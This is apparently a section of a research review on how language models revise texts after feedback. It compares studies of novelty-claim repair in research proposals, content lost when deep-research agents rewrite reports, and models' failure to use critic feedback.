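Du and colleagues first looked at how models write proposals when given the earlier paper. They prepared 30 topics, each with a research problem, a method and a paper that had already established the method. Three models (Qwen3.7 Max, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3) each wrote two proposals per topic with an excerpt from that paper among their sources, and two more with an excerpt from a different paper on the same topic. In the prompt, the researchers asked for the expected contribution relative to the supplied literature, but did not say that the earlier paper had established the method.

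Annotators could judge 175 of the 180 proposals written with the earlier paper in view. Of these, 137 acknowledged that the paper was relevant to the method; a bare citation did not count. Only 61 credited the paper correctly, while 22 credited it for part of the method and claimed the rest, and 92 got the credit wrong. At least 76 proposals therefore acknowledged the paper without crediting it correctly. An evaluator who checked only for acknowledgement would pass 78% of the proposals, but only 35% credited the paper correctly.

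Annotators also found that 96 of 170 proposals misdescribed the paper's method, findings or scope. Seventy-one proposals claimed another specific feature as their contribution, but 37 of those features were in the same paper, like the controller in the table. Another 24 were not in the paper, and annotators could not tell whether the remaining 10 were.

An overall score missed these differences. A model judge rated how new each claim in a proposal sounded and how new it could honestly be called, given the earlier paper. The score was the total amount by which the first rating exceeded the second. Across this experiment and two similar ones, showing the paper to the writer made no clear difference to the score. The researchers also compared each of the 175 proposals with one that the same model had written without the paper. The change in score matched the annotators' judgment of whether the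 paper had led the writer to claim less in only 52% of cases, about what chance would produce. A writer can stop claiming the method as new but overclaim elsewhere, which leaves the total unchanged.

### Three ways to revise 360 proposals

The same model, GPT-6 Sol, then revised all 360 proposals, including the 180 whose writers had seen the earlier paper. It revised each one in three ways.

| | What the reviser received | What it produced |
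|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | The draft and a description of the method | A complete proposal |
| Direct revision | The same, plus an excerpt from the earlier paper and a statement that the paper had established the method | A complete proposal |
| RINI | The same as for direct revision | An audit of the draft's claims, then up to four local edits |

Self-revision is close to a no-feedback control, although the prompt does name the method whose novelty is in question.

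RINI stands for Research Idea Novelty Inspection. The model first quotes up to five claims from the draft and notes whether the proposal presents each one as its own. If the earlier paper already covers a claim, the model quotes the passage that shows this. It also names anything that might still distinguish the proposal once the earlier paper is credited. In a second step, the model uses this audit to rewrite up to four passages. A program then checks the edits and returns the draft unchanged if, for example, they would replace more than about a third of the text.

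One draft introduced a "Token-Level Max-Sum" retriever, which finds the best match in a passage for each word of a query and adds up the scores. ColBERT, an existing search model, already works this way. One of RINI's edits credited ColBERT, and another turned the claimed advantages into questions for the evaluation to test. The proposal kept its method and evaluation plan.

Five student volunteers each judged 216 of the 1,080 pairs of draft and revision, with one person per pair. They saw both texts, the description of the method and the excerpt from the earlier paper. Du and colleagues hid which revision method had produced the text, which model had written the draft and whether that model had seen the paper. They couldn't hide the form of the revision, because a text with four altered passages looks very different from a full rewrite.

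### Successful repair

Annotators recorded separately whether the revision credited the paper correctly and whether it was a "successful repair". For a successful repair, the draft must have had a substantive problem with credit or novelty, and the revision must meet three conditions:

- it resolves the problem;
- it introduces no new substantive error of credit or novelty;
- it keeps the useful research content.

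It is not enough for a revision to delete the word "new" without crediting the earlier paper, or to credit the paper for the trigger while claiming the paper's controller as the proposal's own. Annotators could accept a feature of uncertain novelty if the proposal presented it as something to test.

The combined measure prevents a reviser from scoring well at the expense of the rest of the text. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) dealt with the same problem in *RARR*, a system that corrects a model's factual claims using evidence from the web. They noted that an editor could get a perfect score for supported claims by replacing the whole text with one of the documents it had found. On one set of passages, an older system called EFEC raised the share of supported sentences from 35% to 48%, but human judges found that only 16% of its revisions fully kept the original intent. RARR raised the share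 to 43% and kept the intent in 90% of cases. Gao and colleagues combined the average scores for support and preservation, which gave RARR 57.0 and EFEC 17.1. To judge successful repair, annotators instead check each revision against all the conditions.

A successful repair doesn't show that the proposal is better overall, because the revision can contain other technical faults. Annotators found substantive ones in 121 of RINI's 360 revisions, compared with 92 direct revisions and 67 self-revisions. They did not record whether the reviser had introduced these faults, and they were not asked which text they preferred.

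The main results cover the 240 drafts that annotators marked as needing correction in all three comparisons. The percentages weight the 30 topics equally.

| | Correct credit | Successful repair | Still needs correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | 12.0% | 11.7% | 87.2% |
| Direct revision | 53.2% | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| RINI | 75.3% | 72.2% | 25.9% |

RINI's lead over direct revision in successful repairs is 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 24.5 to 41.4 from resampling whole topics.

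The number of successful repairs also depended on whether the writer of the draft had seen the earlier paper:

| Drafts | Number | Self-revision | Direct revision | RINI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer had not seen the paper | 178 | 1 | 68 | 126 |
| Writer had seen the paper | 62 | 30 | 26 | 46 |

Self-revision almost never worked when neither the writer nor the reviser had the paper. When the writer had seen it, self-revision did about as well as direct revision, even though only direct revision came with the excerpt and a statement of what the paper established. As in the RefineBench and translation studies, feedback helped most when it supplied something the reviser could not get from the draft.

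### Why correct credit was not enough

For direct revision, the rate of correct credit to the paper was 14 percentage points higher than the rate of successful repair. For self-revision and RINI, the two rates were almost equal. Annotators' other answers, which cover all 360 drafts, help explain the difference.

| | Self-revision | Direct revision | RINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New error of credit or novelty | 16 | 29 | 0 |
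| Technical method fully preserved | 359 | 344 | 358 |
| Unsupported claim of novelty remains | 97 | 138 | 64 |
| Names a distinguishing feature that the paper already covers | 25 | 85 | 3 |

Direct revision preserved the method slightly less often, but damage to the research plan from rewriting the whole proposal doesn't explain the 14-point difference. Among the 240 drafts, the shares of direct revisions that succeeded and that still needed correction add up to 100%, so none failed only because it had lost useful content.

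New errors explain at most part of the gap. Across all 360 drafts, 217 direct revisions credited the paper correctly, but annotators classed only 162 direct revisions as successful repairs or as acceptable from the start. At least 55 revisions therefore credited the paper correctly but did not have a good outcome. Annotators classed 29 direct revisions as regressions and could not decide on three. Even if all 32 were among the 55, at least 23 would have credited the paper correctly but left an important problem from the draft uncorrected.

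The most likely problem is that the reviser credited the paper for the method but then claimed another of the paper's features as new, as many of the original proposals had done. Annotators found this in 85 direct revisions and three of RINI's. RINI's audit specifically checks for this, whereas the prompt for direct revision only warned against calling a remaining feature new without support. The true numbers may be higher for both methods, because annotators usually couldn't tell from the excerpt whether the paper covered the feature.

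### Did annotators judge the methods by the same standard?

Only one person judged each pair, so Du and colleagues could not measure agreement directly. However, each draft appeared with three different revisions, and each time the annotator said whether the draft itself needed correction. That answer shouldn't depend on the revision, but for 88 of the 360 drafts, it differed between the pair with the direct revision and the pair with RINI's revision.

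The disagreement went almost entirely one way, whereas ordinary disagreement would go both ways. Annotators marked 85 of the 88 drafts as needing correction only when they saw them beside the direct revision, and none only when they saw them beside RINI's. If we count every answer other than yes as a no, kappa is 0.71 between the labels given beside self-revisions and those given beside RINI's edits, but 0.25 between the labels given beside direct revisions and those given beside RINI's edits. The pattern appears even on a more factual question, where annotators recorded 29 drafts as having no evaluation plan only when they saw them beside a direct revision.

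Du and colleagues don't explain this pattern. A full rewrite may draw more attention to the draft's faults than a few local edits do. The pattern is unlikely to come from a better text making the one beside it look worse. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored several translations on one screen, and the presence of a stronger translation lowered another's score by only about 0.5 points out of 100. Annotators also judged RINI's revisions to be better than the direct ones, so this effect should have made the drafts beside RINI's revisions look worse.

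Whatever the cause, annotators seem to have judged drafts more harshly when they were beside direct revisions. If they also judged the direct revisions more harshly, RINI's lead is inflated. When Du and colleagues left out the 88 drafts with disputed labels, RINI's lead in final texts that needed no further correction fell only from 32.2 to 31.2 points. The disputed drafts therefore account for little of that lead, but leaving them out wouldn't reveal whether annotators judged direct revisions more harshly in general.

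In a second check, two reviewers judged final texts without seeing the drafts or knowing which method had produced each text. The researchers chose one draft from each topic and used both its direct revision and its RINI revision. Each reviewer judged 36 texts. A text judged by both passed only if both said it needed no further correction.

| No further correction needed | All 360 drafts, beside the draft | 30 drafts, final text alone |
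|---|---|---|
| Direct revision | 45.3% | 63.3% (19 of 30) |
| RINI | 77.5% | 80.0% (24 of 30) |
| RINI's lead | 32.2 points | 16.7 points |

In the recheck, the lead is about half as large as in the main evaluation, almost entirely because direct revision did better. We would expect this if annotators had judged direct revisions too harshly in the main evaluation. But the sample is small, and these 30 drafts may have been easier to revise directly. If we treat the two groups as independent, the interval for the lead is about −6 to +39 points, which is consistent with both the full lead from the main evaluation and no lead at all.

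The reviewers' other answers are more favourable to RINI. They said that 11 of the direct revisions and three of RINI's still needed correction, and were unsure about three more of RINI's. The same calculation gives an interval of about 6 to 47 points for this difference. RINI probably leaves fewer false claims of novelty, but there is good reason to doubt that its lead is as large as 33 points. The recheck also covers only part of what successful repair measures, because reviewers who haven't seen the draft can't tell whether the revision kept its content.

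### The audit or the local edits?

RINI differs from direct revision in two main ways: it audits the claims first, and it then changes only a few passages. Du and colleagues did not test these differences separately. They could have had the model rewrite the whole proposal after an audit, or make local edits without one.

Shi and Li (2026), in *MemMend*, tested local editing separately, on answers to questions about long conversations. Local edits scored 0.8 points higher than full rewrites on F1, which here measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. A model judge's scores showed no clear difference. Overlap measures tend to favour small changes, so the F1 difference is weak evidence for local editing. Requiring the model to identify the source of each edit, which resembles one part of RINI's audit, brought no clear gain.

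The best way to revise probably depends on how much of the text a correction affects. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) used automatic measures to evaluate summaries updated with later information. Local repair helped most with specific facts such as changed numbers, but rewriting the summary from scratch scored highest overall, because many updates changed the account of the whole event. Local editing is better suited to crediting an earlier paper, since the research plan can stay as it is.

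Local edits can also leave a text inconsistent. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a passage said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but still said he needs only one hand. In a research proposal, a reviser might credit a paper in the introduction but overlook a sentence in the evaluation plan that still calls the method new.

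Giving a model tools for local edits doesn't guarantee better results. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), four GPT models made long series of edits to work documents. With tools that allowed targeted changes, they scored about 6 points out of 100 lower on an automatic measure of how well they preserved the documents. However, they used the file-writing tool more than code that could make precise changes. RINI enforces local editing, and none of the 291 revisions that passed its checks introduced a new error of credit or novelty.

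The checks also prevented RINI from making many repairs. They rejected the edits to 67 drafts, including all 44 in which annotators found that the problem had not been repaired at all. When the draft needed correction and the edits passed the checks, annotators counted 186 successful repairs and 20 partial ones. Direct revision could try again if a rewrite was much too short or too long, but RINI kept the draft as soon as its edits failed. MemMend allows a second attempt after invalid edits, which might have repaired some of those 44 proposals.

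## Long reports and rubric-graded answers: requests met, other content lost

Most revisers have no limit like RINI's on how much of a draft they may replace. A model that rewrites a long report to carry out one request can drop facts, sources or whole paragraphs that nobody asked it to change. An evaluator who looks only at the requested change will miss these losses.

### What researchers complained about

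*KIWI* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), an early human study, shows how common the problem was. Fifteen people with experience in language-processing research worked to improve model-written answers to research questions. Each person read an answer, wrote an instruction, rated the model's revision and explained the rating, for up to ten rounds. The 234 sessions produced 1,260 revisions by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

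The researchers rated 59% of GPT-4's revisions good, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5 and 27% for Llama 2. The scale had three levels:

- **Good.** The revision followed the instruction.
- **Neutral.** It followed part of the instruction.
- **Bad.** It didn't follow the instruction at all, or it left the answer in an undesirable state.

This scale mixes the two questions. A revision that carries out the instruction but spoils another paragraph fits both "good" and "bad". The written explanations are more informative. GPT-4 sorted those for the 760 revisions rated neutral or bad:

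| Main complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| The model made changes nobody requested | 31% |
| It ignored the instruction | 21% |
| It broke a constraint, such as length or position | 11% |
| It fitted the new material in badly | 9% |
| Other | 28% |

Unrequested changes were the most common complaint, even though the prompt told the models to preserve all relevant information from the previous answer. In one session, a researcher asked for a shorter answer, and the model dropped the explanation of gradient descent. The researcher had to use the next instruction to get it back. Another researcher asked for no more than three sentences on each method's advantages and disadvantages. The model shortened those paragraphs but also added a new one and removed other information.

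The percentages are approximate. GPT-4 sorted the explanations, and its agreement with people on 22 of them had a kappa of 0.72. The ratings were fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.59 on the 65 revisions that second annotators also rated. The reviser did not cause every failure. Xu and colleagues examined 20 failed requests for new information, and in six the search tool had found nothing relevant.

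### Incorporation rate and break rate

To count regressions, evaluators need a list of what the draft got right. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from XtraGPT's) uses rubrics for this, which list the criteria for a good answer to each question. Its evaluation, Mr Dre, tests deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. It uses 266 questions from three existing datasets, whose expert-written rubrics average between 13 and 26 criteria per question.

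A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each criterion 1 if the report covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not. The report's coverage is the weighted average of these scores. The same model, given another prompt, rewrites an unmet criterion as a casual request, such as a request for a section on how a small, high-quality dataset can match a much larger one. The agent then revises its report.

Two rates describe the result. If s is a criterion's score in the draft and s′ its score in the revision, then:

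Incorporation rate = (requested criteria with s′ = 1) / (all requested criteria)

Break rate = (criteria with s > 0 and s′ < s) / (all criteria with s > 0)

The incorporation rate is the share of requests that the revision followed. The break rate is the share of previously covered criteria on which the revision did worse. Scoring is reversed for criteria that describe content a report should avoid.

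Suppose a longer report on the Mill Street bridge has six equally important criteria, and the critic asks only for the cost of the work:

| Criterion | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | 1 | 1 |
| Reason for the work | 1 | 1 |
| Access on foot | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bus diversion | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cost (requested) | 0 | 1 |
| Effect on local shops | 0 | 0 |

The revision made the one change the critic asked for, so the incorporation rate is 1/1, or 100%. The draft covered four criteria at least partly, and the revision covers two of those less well, so the break rate is 2/4, or 50%. Coverage is 3.5/6, or 58%, both before and after the revision.

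The break rate counts a small loss the same as a total one and leaves out improvements elsewhere. A report can therefore have a high break rate and still get better overall, so the change in coverage matters too.

### One request met, several criteria damaged

The table shows results for feedback that contained a single request for content. The last three columns give the change in coverage on each dataset, in percentage points.

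| Agent | Incorporation rate | Break rate | ResearchRubrics | Dr. Bench | ResearcherBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | −6.6 | −2.0 | −9.1 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | −11.5 | −8.3 | −10.4 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | −11.5 | −5.3 | −8.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 90.2% | 31.5% | −9.2 | −0.9 | −5.0 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | −2.7 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

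All five agents carried out at least 90% of the requests, but coverage fell on every dataset for four of them and hardly changed overall for the fifth, DR Tulu. An evaluation that measured only the follow rate would miss these drops in coverage.

One sound request can make a report worse. Suppose a report covers nine of 13 criteria, roughly the average for OpenAI's agent on ResearcherBench. If the revision damages 30% of those nine, nearly three criteria get worse, while the request can repair only one. When the feedback contained several requests, coverage was higher for all the agents, partly because more criteria could be repaired and partly because a smaller share of the covered criteria got worse.

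Chen and colleagues summarise their results by saying that agents regress on 16–28% of previously covered content, which seems to conflict with break rates of up to 38.6%. The summary range matches each agent's average across three kinds of feedback:

| Agent | "Reflect and revise" | One content request | One format request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.9% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 19.8% |
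| Sonar | 20.5% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.5% |
| LangChain | 8.5% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| Tongyi | 9.9% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 21.5% |
| DR Tulu | 11.4% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 16.3% |

For every agent, a specific content request did more damage than a vague instruction to reflect on the report and revise it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a specific target makes agents edit more aggressively.

The losses after format requests are the hardest to excuse, because these requests concern only structure or style. In one example, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir, and the revision left out a whole paragraph.

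Citations also got worse. After one content request, the share of cited claims supported by the cited pages fell by 10 to 17 percentage points for OpenAI's agent, depending on the dataset. When told only to reflect and revise, Sonar returned reports with no citations 68% of the time. A reader checking that a requested point had been added could easily miss these citation problems.

Only model judges scored the reports. Two researchers reviewed 60 of the judge's verdicts, taken from 30 criteria that it had scored as satisfied in the draft and broken in the revision, and agreed with 96% of them. This is evidence that the reported breaks were real, although the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have swayed them. The review covered only reported breaks, so it can't show how many the judge missed. The researchers also checked 100 of the simulated requests and found nearly all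 of them natural, specific to the draft and possible to act on. Nobody asked people whether the revised reports were better overall.

### More rounds and attempted remedies

On 75 of the questions, Chen and colleagues continued to a fourth turn, so each agent wrote a first report and three revisions. Each revision responded to one new content request. They compared each agent's coverage with what it would have achieved by carrying out every request and losing nothing. By the fourth turn, OpenAI's agent was 9 points short of that ideal and Sonar was 26 points short. Break rates were still about 20% to 30%.

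The agents also undid their own corrections. Sonar met about 90% of the requests in each new round, but by the fourth turn its report satisfied only 66% of all the requests made so far, even though the earlier ones were still in the prompt. Checking only the latest round's requests would miss this loss.

The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan with an instruction to change nothing else. In the other, a separate model with web search, Qwen3-30B, revised the report in place of the research agent. The table shows the results after one content request, with changes in percentage points.

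| | Break rate | Coverage | Cited claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

The remedies worked fairly well for content. The edit plan cut the break rate by almost half and the separate reviser cut it by almost two thirds, which turned OpenAI's loss of coverage into a gain. But OpenAI's citations got worse under both remedies. The remedies also did little for format requests, where OpenAI's break rate fell only from 19.1% to 14.5% with the plan and 16.8% with the separate reviser.

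Qwen3-30B is fairly small, so its success suggests that much of the damage came from asking a research agent to write the report again, rather than from a lack of ability. A stronger agent may not solve the problem. OpenAI's larger o3 agent had a break rate of 19.1% after a content request, though it was tested on only ten questions, too few for a reliable comparison.

### Damage that programs can measure

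Newer models also lose content. Laban and colleagues gave models pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect editor would restore the original, so any difference in content is damage. How much of the original remained was measured by programs written for each of 52 kinds of document, rather than by model judges.

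| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |

These scores show how small losses build up over repeated edits. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a test with a single revision can't show how well a reviser preserves a text over a long project. However, the scores are not break rates, and the instructions were to reorganise documents, not improve them.

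### Advice about the research instead of the report

The requests in Mr Dre named missing content. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested broader advice about how the agent had done its research. GPT-4.1 looked for patterns in the criteria that a report had met and missed, then wrote feedback on two or three themes. The feedback might tell the agent to consult the text of a law instead of summaries, but the agent had to find the relevant facts itself.

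Three models running in LangChain's agent, which is also in the tables above, wrote reports on 50 research tasks. GPT-5.2 judged whether each report met each criterion. The table gives weighted scores out of 100, followed by the share of previously met criteria that each revision no longer met.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 37.8 | 44.8 | 57.2 |
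| Revised without feedback | 40.2 | 44.9 | 56.7 |
| After one round of feedback | 53.1 | 56.2 | 65.4 |
| After two rounds of feedback | 54.5 | 51.2 | 69.4 |
| Criteria lost in round one | 14.5% | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| Criteria lost in round two | 18.6% | 23.6% | 9.0% |

One round of feedback raised scores by 8 to 15 points, while revision without feedback barely raised them. When DeepSeek revised its reports without feedback, they met 199 criteria they had previously missed but no longer met 198 others, so the score hardly changed.

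Sabharwal and colleagues also report an incorporation rate, which was 35% to 40% in the first round. This is the share of all unmet criteria that the revision satisfied, whether or not the feedback concerned them, so it isn't directly comparable with the 90% in Mr Dre. Their loss rates aren't directly comparable with Mr Dre's break rates either, because a criterion counts as lost only if it goes from met to unmet.

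GPT-4.1 gained 374 criteria and lost 166 in the first round, a net gain of 208. In the second round it gained 219 and lost 281, a net loss of 62. A better draft has fewer faults to correct and more good material to damage, so a reviser that keeps correcting and damaging at the same rates will eventually lose more criteria than it gains. GPT-4.1's score tended to fall in the second round on tasks where it was already high (66 on average) and to rise where it was low (45). Chance explains part of this pattern, since an unusually lucky score tends to be followed by a lower one.

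How much text each model kept may explain the differences between them. LangChain's agent redoes the research and rewrites the whole report in every round. In the second round, GPT-4.1 kept only 2% of the five-word sequences and 27% of the sources from its previous report. DeepSeek kept 27% of the sequences and 54% of the sources, and it lost far fewer criteria. This is only a correlation across three models, but it fits the success of RINI's local edits.

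In Mr Dre, LangChain's agent, running mainly on GPT-4.1 mini, lost 5 to 12 points of coverage after a single content request. Here, the same model in the same agent gained 15 points from broad feedback. The questions, judges and scores also differ, so the kind of feedback may not be the cause of the different results. However, a complete rewrite can offset the criteria it loses by meeting new ones, and broad feedback gives it many chances to do so instead of the one it gets from a single request.

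### Every request met, but the answer still fails

*Seq@K* examines individual revisions. It measures how often a model solves a task within K attempts, with feedback after each failure. Many tasks have several criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

The researchers classified 842 revisions by how much of the feedback each one had carried out:

| Requests carried out | Revisions | Share |
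|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 22% |
| At least one, fully or partly | 289 | 34% |
| All | 367 | 44% |

The researchers also describe revisions outside this count that did not act on the feedback. In one case, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and was instructed to decline other topics. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that the model should have declined, but in its revision GPT-5.2 still answered and only changed which painting job it recommended.

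The failures mentioned earlier, in which a revision met every request but broke something else, were much more common in the written tasks than in programming, which supplied at most a third of the revisions. GPT-5.2's review of a podcast for ethical problems, which had 18 requirements, shows how a revision can break what was right:

| Attempt | Requirements failed | Newly fixed | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
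| 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16 | | |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16 | 4 | |
| 3 | 4, 16 | 8, 11 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | |
| 5 | 11 | 4 | 11 |

Requirement 4 was to point out damaging generalisations about groups of people. Requirement 11 was to refer seriously unethical content to someone else instead of rewriting it. The last revision dealt with the generalisations but broke requirement 11 by offering rewrites. All five attempts failed equally by the strict standard, but the last one met 17 requirements and the first only 14. A revision can therefore fail because of a regression and still be much better than the draft.

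Models, rather than people, classified the revisions. The researchers first read some revisions and found 14 that did not act on the feedback, including the one about painting. They used these and 11 randomly chosen tasks to develop a prompt for Claude Opus 5.5. For each revision, the model listed the requests, judged whether the next attempt satisfied them and quoted its evidence. Its input left out which model had written the text and whether the attempt had passed.

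Claude Sonnet then classified 165 of the revisions independently and chose the same category as Opus for 80% of them (kappa 0.73). Kappa was only 0.53 on CLBench DKR, a set of specialist reasoning tasks that includes the podcast review. Those are among the tasks where broken criteria mattered most. Two Claude models may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that people would classify the revisions the same way.

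### Critics that know the marking scheme

*Seq@K* also tested how much seeing the rubric helps a critic. Five models each attempted 30 of the CLBench DKR tasks up to five times, under four conditions. For each task, the researchers took the attempt that met the most criteria and calculated the share of the first attempt's failures that it fixed.

| What the reviser received | Failed criteria repaired | Met criteria lost |
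|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each attempt started afresh | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| Earlier attempts and the news that they had failed | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| Feedback from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| Feedback from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% | 2.1% |

Fresh attempts are a useful control because every condition benefits equally from choosing the best of several tries. Feedback from a critic without the rubric repaired no more than fresh attempts did. The figures in the last column are low partly because of this selection, since an attempt that broke many criteria would rarely be the best one. These figures are therefore not comparable with the break rates in Mr Dre.

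With the rubric, the critics' feedback led to twice as many repairs. For two of the five models, the style of feedback also differed between conditions, but the other three improved by 28 to 42 points without that difference. This agrees with RefineBench, where Lee and colleagues found that models could correct most faults once told which criteria they had failed.

It also has the same weakness, because the critic's advice came from the criteria the judge then applied. A critic without the rubric might give sound advice about a fault the rubric doesn't mention. If the reviser followed that advice, readers might prefer the new answer, but the repair rate would stay the same.

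## Why following feedback and improving the text come apart

No two of the main studies measured following and quality in quite the same way. The table gives one result from each.

| Study | Task | Who judged | Followed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2022 | Reddit summaries, best of 20 revisions | The researchers | 72%, at least one point | 67% win rate over the draft |
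| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Reddit summaries, one revision | Hired annotators | 50%, most important point | 64% win rate over the draft |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Answers with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | Model judge | 96% of errors fixed | 45% win rate over a revision without feedback |
| Raunak and colleagues | Translations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Automatic measures | 72% and 55% of marked passages changed | Average scores of 82.2 and 82.4 |
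| Rashkin and colleagues | Feedback on stories, GPT-4 | Annotators | Nobody revised the stories | Advice scored 0.83 out of 1 for soundness |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Interview summaries, Llama 3 8B | The researchers for following, GPT-4 for quality | 96% | 17% of summaries more accurate |
| Jourdan and colleagues | Scientific paragraphs | Researchers | At most 83% | At least 8% of the revisions that followed were unacceptable |
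| XtraGPT | Passages from research papers | Annotators | 3.78 out of 5 | 3.23 out of 5 for acceptance |
| Du and colleagues, direct revision | Research proposals | Student volunteers | 53% credited the earlier paper correctly | 39% successful repairs |
| Mr Dre, OpenAI's agent | Long reports, one content request | Model judge | 94% of requests | Coverage down 2 to 9 points |

The follow rates can't be ranked, because each study set its own standard for following. The studies also measured quality differently, so a text that wins 45% of comparisons with another revision may be better than one that wins 64% of comparisons with a weak draft. Even within a row, the two figures may cover different texts. Wadhwa and colleagues, for example, checked 50 revisions for following but scored 267 summaries for accuracy. The safest comparisons are between conditions in the same study, such as revision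 with and without feedback.

Seven causes can separate the two results, and several may affect the same revision.

### Wrong or trivial advice

Following wrong advice makes a text worse, and following trivial advice hardly changes its quality. Madaan and colleagues blamed bad feedback for most of the failures they found in programming and mathematics.

For prose, the story experiment shows that feedback can be specific without being important. Annotators gave GPT-4's feedback 0.94 out of 1 for being specific to the story, but 0.76 for fixing the story's biggest problem. Specific requests are easy to carry out and check, so they can produce a high follow rate whether or not they matter. When Rashkin and colleagues asked the critics for one sentence of feedback, the average score for fixing the biggest problem was 0.54. It rose to 0.72 when they asked for a list and named the kinds of fault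 to consider. A list is more likely to include the main problem, though it can also include more trivial requests.

A skilled editor can test whether the feedback is the problem by carrying out the request on the original draft. If the editor's version is no better than the original, a reviser that follows the feedback more closely won't help.

### Good advice that the reviser doesn't use

A reviser may also fail to act on sound advice. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, studied this by giving models feedback from a critic that had the correct answer. The nine tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, two of trivia questions, three of multiple-choice exam questions and two kinds of long multiplication. Each question has one right answer, so using good feedback and improving the answer are nearly the same thing.

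When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. It was told not to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it did. The original model then tried again up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in context.

Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the score each model would have reached if it had made full use of the feedback, allowing for faulty feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that score. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%. Detailed feedback still helped. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

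The researchers had o4-mini classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made at the end. On the four tasks they report, it attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Two human annotators checked 50 errors per task, and o4-mini's labels matched theirs 96% of the time.

Multiple-choice questions give the clearest sign that difficulty was not the only obstacle. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would succeed by the fourth attempt, but the models often repeated the same one or two options.

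Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Confidence.** Models that assigned a higher probability to their first answer were no more likely to stay wrong.
- **Familiarity.** Accuracy showed no consistent relation to how often people view the Wikipedia pages of the people or things in a question.
- **Length of reasoning.** Problems that needed more steps were hardly more resistant to feedback.
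- **Unusually hard questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

None of these explains the plateau. Making the models' output more random barely helped. Discarding answers the models had already tried helped more, but scores still fell short of the ceiling.

Some of this "resistance" may have been reasonable. In one published example, the question is "Which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution?" and Llama 4 Scout answers wheat. The feedback is to find the cereal that came first, but it doesn't name that cereal or give any evidence against wheat. The model answers wheat again, which is defensible.

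This may also explain why models did much better in RefineBench, where the feedback stated which criteria the response had failed, than with Jiang and colleagues' critic, which had to withhold the correct answer. The models in *Feedback Friction* are also old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current ones. If a second reviser, or a more direct wording of the same request, produces a good revision, the problem was the first reviser.

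### Literal compliance and damage elsewhere

A reviser can do exactly what the critic asked without fixing the problem. Suppose the critic of the bridge summary writes "Mention the closure", and the reviser adds "The council is also planning a closure." That follows the request, but readers still don't know that the bridge will close to cars, or when. The request was sound, since a sensible reading of it would have improved the summary.

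In Du and colleagues' study, direct revision often failed in a similar way, crediting an earlier paper for a method and then claiming another of its features as new. Vague complaints increase this risk. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that when a user says something is wrong without giving a correction, a judge may not have enough information to tell whether the revision is right. In that case, the judge can see only that the reviser responded to the complaint.

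A reviser can also make the requested change well but damage other parts of the text. The clearest example is in Mr Dre, where agents revising reports met nearly every request but lost other material. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that revises entire research papers. They found that models tended to shorten a paper drastically when asked to output all of it, so they had the reviser specify each passage to replace instead.

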